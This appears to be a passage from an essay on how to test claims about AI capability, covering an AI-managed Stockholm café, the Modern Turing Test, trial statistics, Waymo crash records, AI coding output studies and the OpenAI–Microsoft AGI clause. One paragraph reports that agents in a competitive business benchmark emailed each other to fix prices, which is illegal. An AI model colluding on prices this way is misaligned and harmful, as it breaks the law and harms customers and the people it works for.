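The other business is a café in Stockholm whose manager, Mona, originally ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, credits Mona with arranging electricity, internet access, job advertisements and a permit for outdoor seating. But in about a month, Mona spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, and the café took in $5,700. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026).

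By November Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the café was still unprofitable. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, explains that Mona noticed in the summer that unsold pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering fresh food. People who came in for lunch found only one kind of wrapped chocolate ball and left.

The losses prove little, because new cafés often lose money at first and nobody gave a human manager the same premises and budget for comparison. The forgotten orders and policies are more informative, because human managers rarely forget on this scale. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona lost track of purchases once they dropped out of the text the model could take in at one time. Better record-keeping software might fix that, but a competent manager would start a list without being told. A place to keep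 notes may not be enough either, since in Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its notepad and never looked at them again.

### Turning $100,000 into $1,000,000

Andon Market opened with the same sum that Mustafa Suleyman would give an AI system in his Modern Turing Test. To pass, the system would have to multiply that sum by ten within several months, which would require growth of about 47% a month over six months. Luna fell far short of that rate, but so do most human shopkeepers, so a system could fail the test and still perform at or above the median of skilled adults.

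A single pass would be weak evidence too, because chance plays a large part in business. A system could stake everything on a gamble that pays ten times the stake. At fair odds it would succeed one time in ten, so a developer who ran ten copies separately would probably have a success to show. The starting amount also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its $500 on average in the simulation, but a business with one 12-slot vending machine is too small to put $100,000 to use, so a system trying to grow that sum would have to find a larger market.

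Scoring agents only by money also rewards conduct that an employer would not accept. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, the agents emailed each other to coordinate their prices, which is illegal for real competitors in many countries. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

Suleyman's test includes customers, suppliers and months of changing circumstances, which most benchmarks lack. It could become a fair test of the Competent level if the organisers gave human entrepreneurs the same starting capital, ran each system many times, disqualified illegal profits, and set the pass mark at the human median instead of a million dollars.

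### Putting a person in the system's place

The same kind of comparison would help to interpret the other trials, because DeepMind's levels are defined by what skilled people achieve. Bean and colleagues compared their chatbots with internet searches, which is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot. Researchers could find out what the chatbots lacked by having doctors answer similar participants through the same chat window, without revealing who was typing. If those participants then named a relevant condition 80% of the time, most of the chatbots' shortfall would come from a lack of skill. If they managed only 40%, the main causes would be text chat and what lay people do with advice. Doctors would probably do considerably better than the 2024 models, since they would ask about missing symptoms and say which condition they thought most likely.

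For METR's trial, the substitute would be a capable programmer who had never seen the project. An expert might well lose time explaining the code to such a helper and checking the result, but that wouldn't show that the helper couldn't program. The 2025 slowdown is therefore the result that best fits the view that trials measure working arrangements. The improvement in Anthropic's shop after the company changed the tools partly fits that view.

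A human manager who ran the Stockholm café entirely through Slack would also make mistakes, perhaps about what customers wanted at lunchtime. But a human seems much less likely to order eggs for a café without a stove, and then thousands of gloves. Those orders, like the endless discounts and the contradictory advice about a brain haemorrhage, suggest that the systems had not demonstrated the skill in question.

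Results of this second kind can count against a claim under Principle 4, because the principle requires a demonstration of the task that the claim describes. The models in the medical study demonstrated that they could name likely conditions from a complete written case, but not that they could advise a patient. A benchmark that lists "medical diagnosis" as a task therefore has to specify which of these two abilities it covers. Researchers can test either one before release, using volunteers and invented cases.

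## Records of systems in use: roads, firms and profits

Like work samples, trials with volunteers can reveal common failures but easily miss rare ones. Systems in ordinary use do far more tasks, run for years and meet situations that no tester thought of. Principle 4 leaves deployment out of the definition of AGI, but deployment may be the only practical source of some of the evidence that a system meets it.

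### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a system with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

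The 3/p approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one disastrous error per 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without such an error, more than twice as many as GDPval contains. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

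The result applies only to conditions like those of the trials, so a hundred error-free contracts from one law firm are weak evidence about another firm's contracts. Independence between failures is also a strong assumption for software, because copies of a program share its flaws and one unforeseen situation could make them all fail on the same day.

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

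That is the minimum, for a fleet with a perfect record. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, estimating its death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. Collecting that data would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish this kind of safety by test driving before release and will need other methods as well.

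Driving is not a counterexample to Principle 4, because a full demonstration before deployment is possible, though nobody can afford it. A test fleet of 2,500 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six months. Covering them in deployment costs less because passengers pay for the rides.

Most cognitive tasks also need far less evidence. If the median accountant makes a serious error in one set of accounts out of 200, about 600 sets without a serious error would show that a system errs less often. A program might prepare 600 sets in a day, but finding that many realistic cases, and accountants to check the results, would take much longer.

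### 271 million miles without a driver

DeepMind modelled its levels on the standard ones for automated driving, and driverless taxis now have a long enough record to show what evidence from real-world use looks like. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, place the American company Waymo's taxis at Level 4 on the driving scale. A Level 4 car drives itself without human intervention, but only under certain conditions, whereas a Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a person could. The two levels differ in generality, so a safe record in Phoenix cannot raise a car from Level 4 to Level 5. Even a perfect driverless car would be a narrow system in DeepMind's terms.

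By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police records for the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The figures include every crash of the listed types, regardless of fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
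|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo says it had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true rate is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be much above 0.03 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate.

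Deaths alone are a different matter. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, a fleet would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with none would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. A fleet that had caused one death would need about 435 million miles. (The national rate also covers freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to what Waymo's cars should achieve on city streets.)

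The comparison has other limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. It excludes freeways, where the company has driven too little for a comparison, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. It does not adjust for the time of day, though crashes are more frequent late at night. A car in an unusual situation can also ask a human agent for information, so the record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff who assist them.

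The figures come from Waymo and favour its own product. Outsiders can check much of the work, because Waymo uses crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety agency, publishes its data, and uses peer-reviewed methods. One adjustment favours Waymo, which raises the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is.

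Even a fair comparison of these rates would not produce a percentile, because the benchmark is the average of all driving, including by people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If nine drivers out of ten have one crash per million miles and the tenth has 11, the average is two, so a system with 1.5 beats the average while being worse than 90% of drivers. Waymo's lead is large enough to make that unlikely in its case, but nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers to check, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

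A study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo narrows the reference group. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The second comparison is close to the one that Morris and colleagues recommend for a self-driving car.

When a system is compared with local people, its score also depends on where it works. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but it is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. This is because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

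Even within driving, Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions. Part of this difference may reflect other people's driving, since a car that never runs a red light can still be hit from behind.

The totals combine many versions of Waymo's software, and a new version could be better or worse than the record suggests. Waymo therefore judges whether a version is safe before releasing it, using tests and a written argument called a safety case, and treats the crash figures as a later check. In one such test, it simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other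 driver. Waymo chose which crashes to reconstruct and how the other driver would behave, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the record from real roads, but Waymo could run it without carrying passengers.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Crashes are easy to count, and American states already record how often people crash. Firms rarely have anything comparable for office work, so they count output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got merged into the company's software per month.

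*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted the tools and kept rising with use, to an estimated 1.46 times the earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the figure is uncertain. Other statistical methods give an average effect of adoption of between about 14% and 42%.

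The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. He and colleagues add that none of this shows how valuable the extra code was.

The company's volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

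The company still merged 85% of pull requests, compared with 91% before. This does not establish that AI-written code had become nearly as acceptable as human code, because a merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the reviewing changed along with the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

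### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of the process among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task on their own.

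For developers using all three, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by about 50%, and releases (versions packaged for users) by only 30%. Lines of code rose 17-fold, but that is a poor measure of work because AI agents tend to write longer code than necessary.

Some of these gains could have come from people adopting a tool just as they were starting a busy project. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. The effect was 23% for Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, compared with 109% for the agents that work alongside a developer.

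The drop between commits and releases fits the weak-link hypothesis, which holds that the stages people still perform limit the output of the whole process. Somebody has to decide what to build, review the code and publish it. The independent agents could not publish releases, so they contribute nothing to the 30%. Demirer and colleagues express the limit as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

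A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how severe this limit is. If X is the amount of AI-written code, H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1, then output is

Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount of code. To get beyond that, the company needs more human effort or an AI system that can take over the human stages too.

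Released software then needs users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. They cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. Firms also take time to reorganise around a new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, so output can lag behind what a system can do for several reasons at once.

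### Why output is not a capability score

Suppose a company with reviewers to spare adopts an AI system that writes code as well as the median programmer, and its output doubles. Another company adopts a system that performs at the 90th percentile but has only one overworked reviewer, and its output rises by 10%. Ranking the systems by the companies' gains in output would put the weaker one first. The same system could also score differently at the two companies.

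Rising output does not show that a system has improved. In He and colleagues' data, output rose around the releases of new models, but it rose just as much around a fake release date the researchers set in August 2025, when no new model appeared. AI use was growing so quickly throughout the company that they could not separate the effect of better models from the effects of greater use or experience.

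Demirer and colleagues are more willing to credit the models. Among people who adopted the programming agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early adopters of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the period, showed no such rise. The timing supports their view, but the Claude Code users had all been practising for the same number of months, so practice could still explain part of the rise. Giving equally experienced people the same tasks with either the old or the new model would separate the two explanations much more cleanly.

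Output figures are the right evidence for claims about output. A company's claim that AI has doubled the amount of software it ships can be checked against its releases, but not by testing the model. He and colleagues also found a cost that a test would have missed. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company they studied increased its spending on Claude Code from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

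### The $100 billion definition

Profit depends on even more factors besides capability, yet a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, reportedly used profit to define AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to Microsoft's 2019 investment. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology, but would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter gave the two companies no way to determine when that had happened.

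In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the agreement as requiring the systems both to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and to generate those returns.

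These accounts differ on whether the systems must earn $100 billion or only be able to earn it. If the ability is enough, OpenAI could claim AGI before earning the money, but the evidence would be a sales forecast, and Principle 4 requires a demonstration. If the systems must actually earn the money, the test requires years of deployment. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and, according to The Decoder, did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

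A test of realised profit would miss a capable system that nobody sells. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, earned nothing from the public because OpenAI shelved it. A developer that gave away an excellent model would also fail the test, and several developers with equally good models might fail if competition forced their prices down to their costs. Spending more on data centres would reduce profit and so postpone AGI as the test defines it, even if the spending made the models better.

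Profit alone would also let narrow systems pass. A program that only chose which advertisements to show could earn $10 billion a year and reach $100 billion after ten years without becoming more capable. The two-part version in The Decoder's account would exclude this program because it does not outperform people at most valuable work. But in that version, the profit condition can only delay recognition of a system that has already met the condition about work.

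The number made more sense as a contract term, because accountants could check it and it protected investors from losing their rights before they had received their returns. That purpose had little to do with what the systems could do.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that OpenAI would no longer be the sole judge of whether it had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel could have examined test results and work samples as well as financial accounts, but it would still have needed a definition to apply, and the companies had not published the one in their contract. In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process remained the same.

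Two months later, the clause appears to have ended. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it has.

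By the time OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that September, such claims therefore no longer seem to have affected what the company owed Microsoft. The payments and the licence now end on fixed dates.
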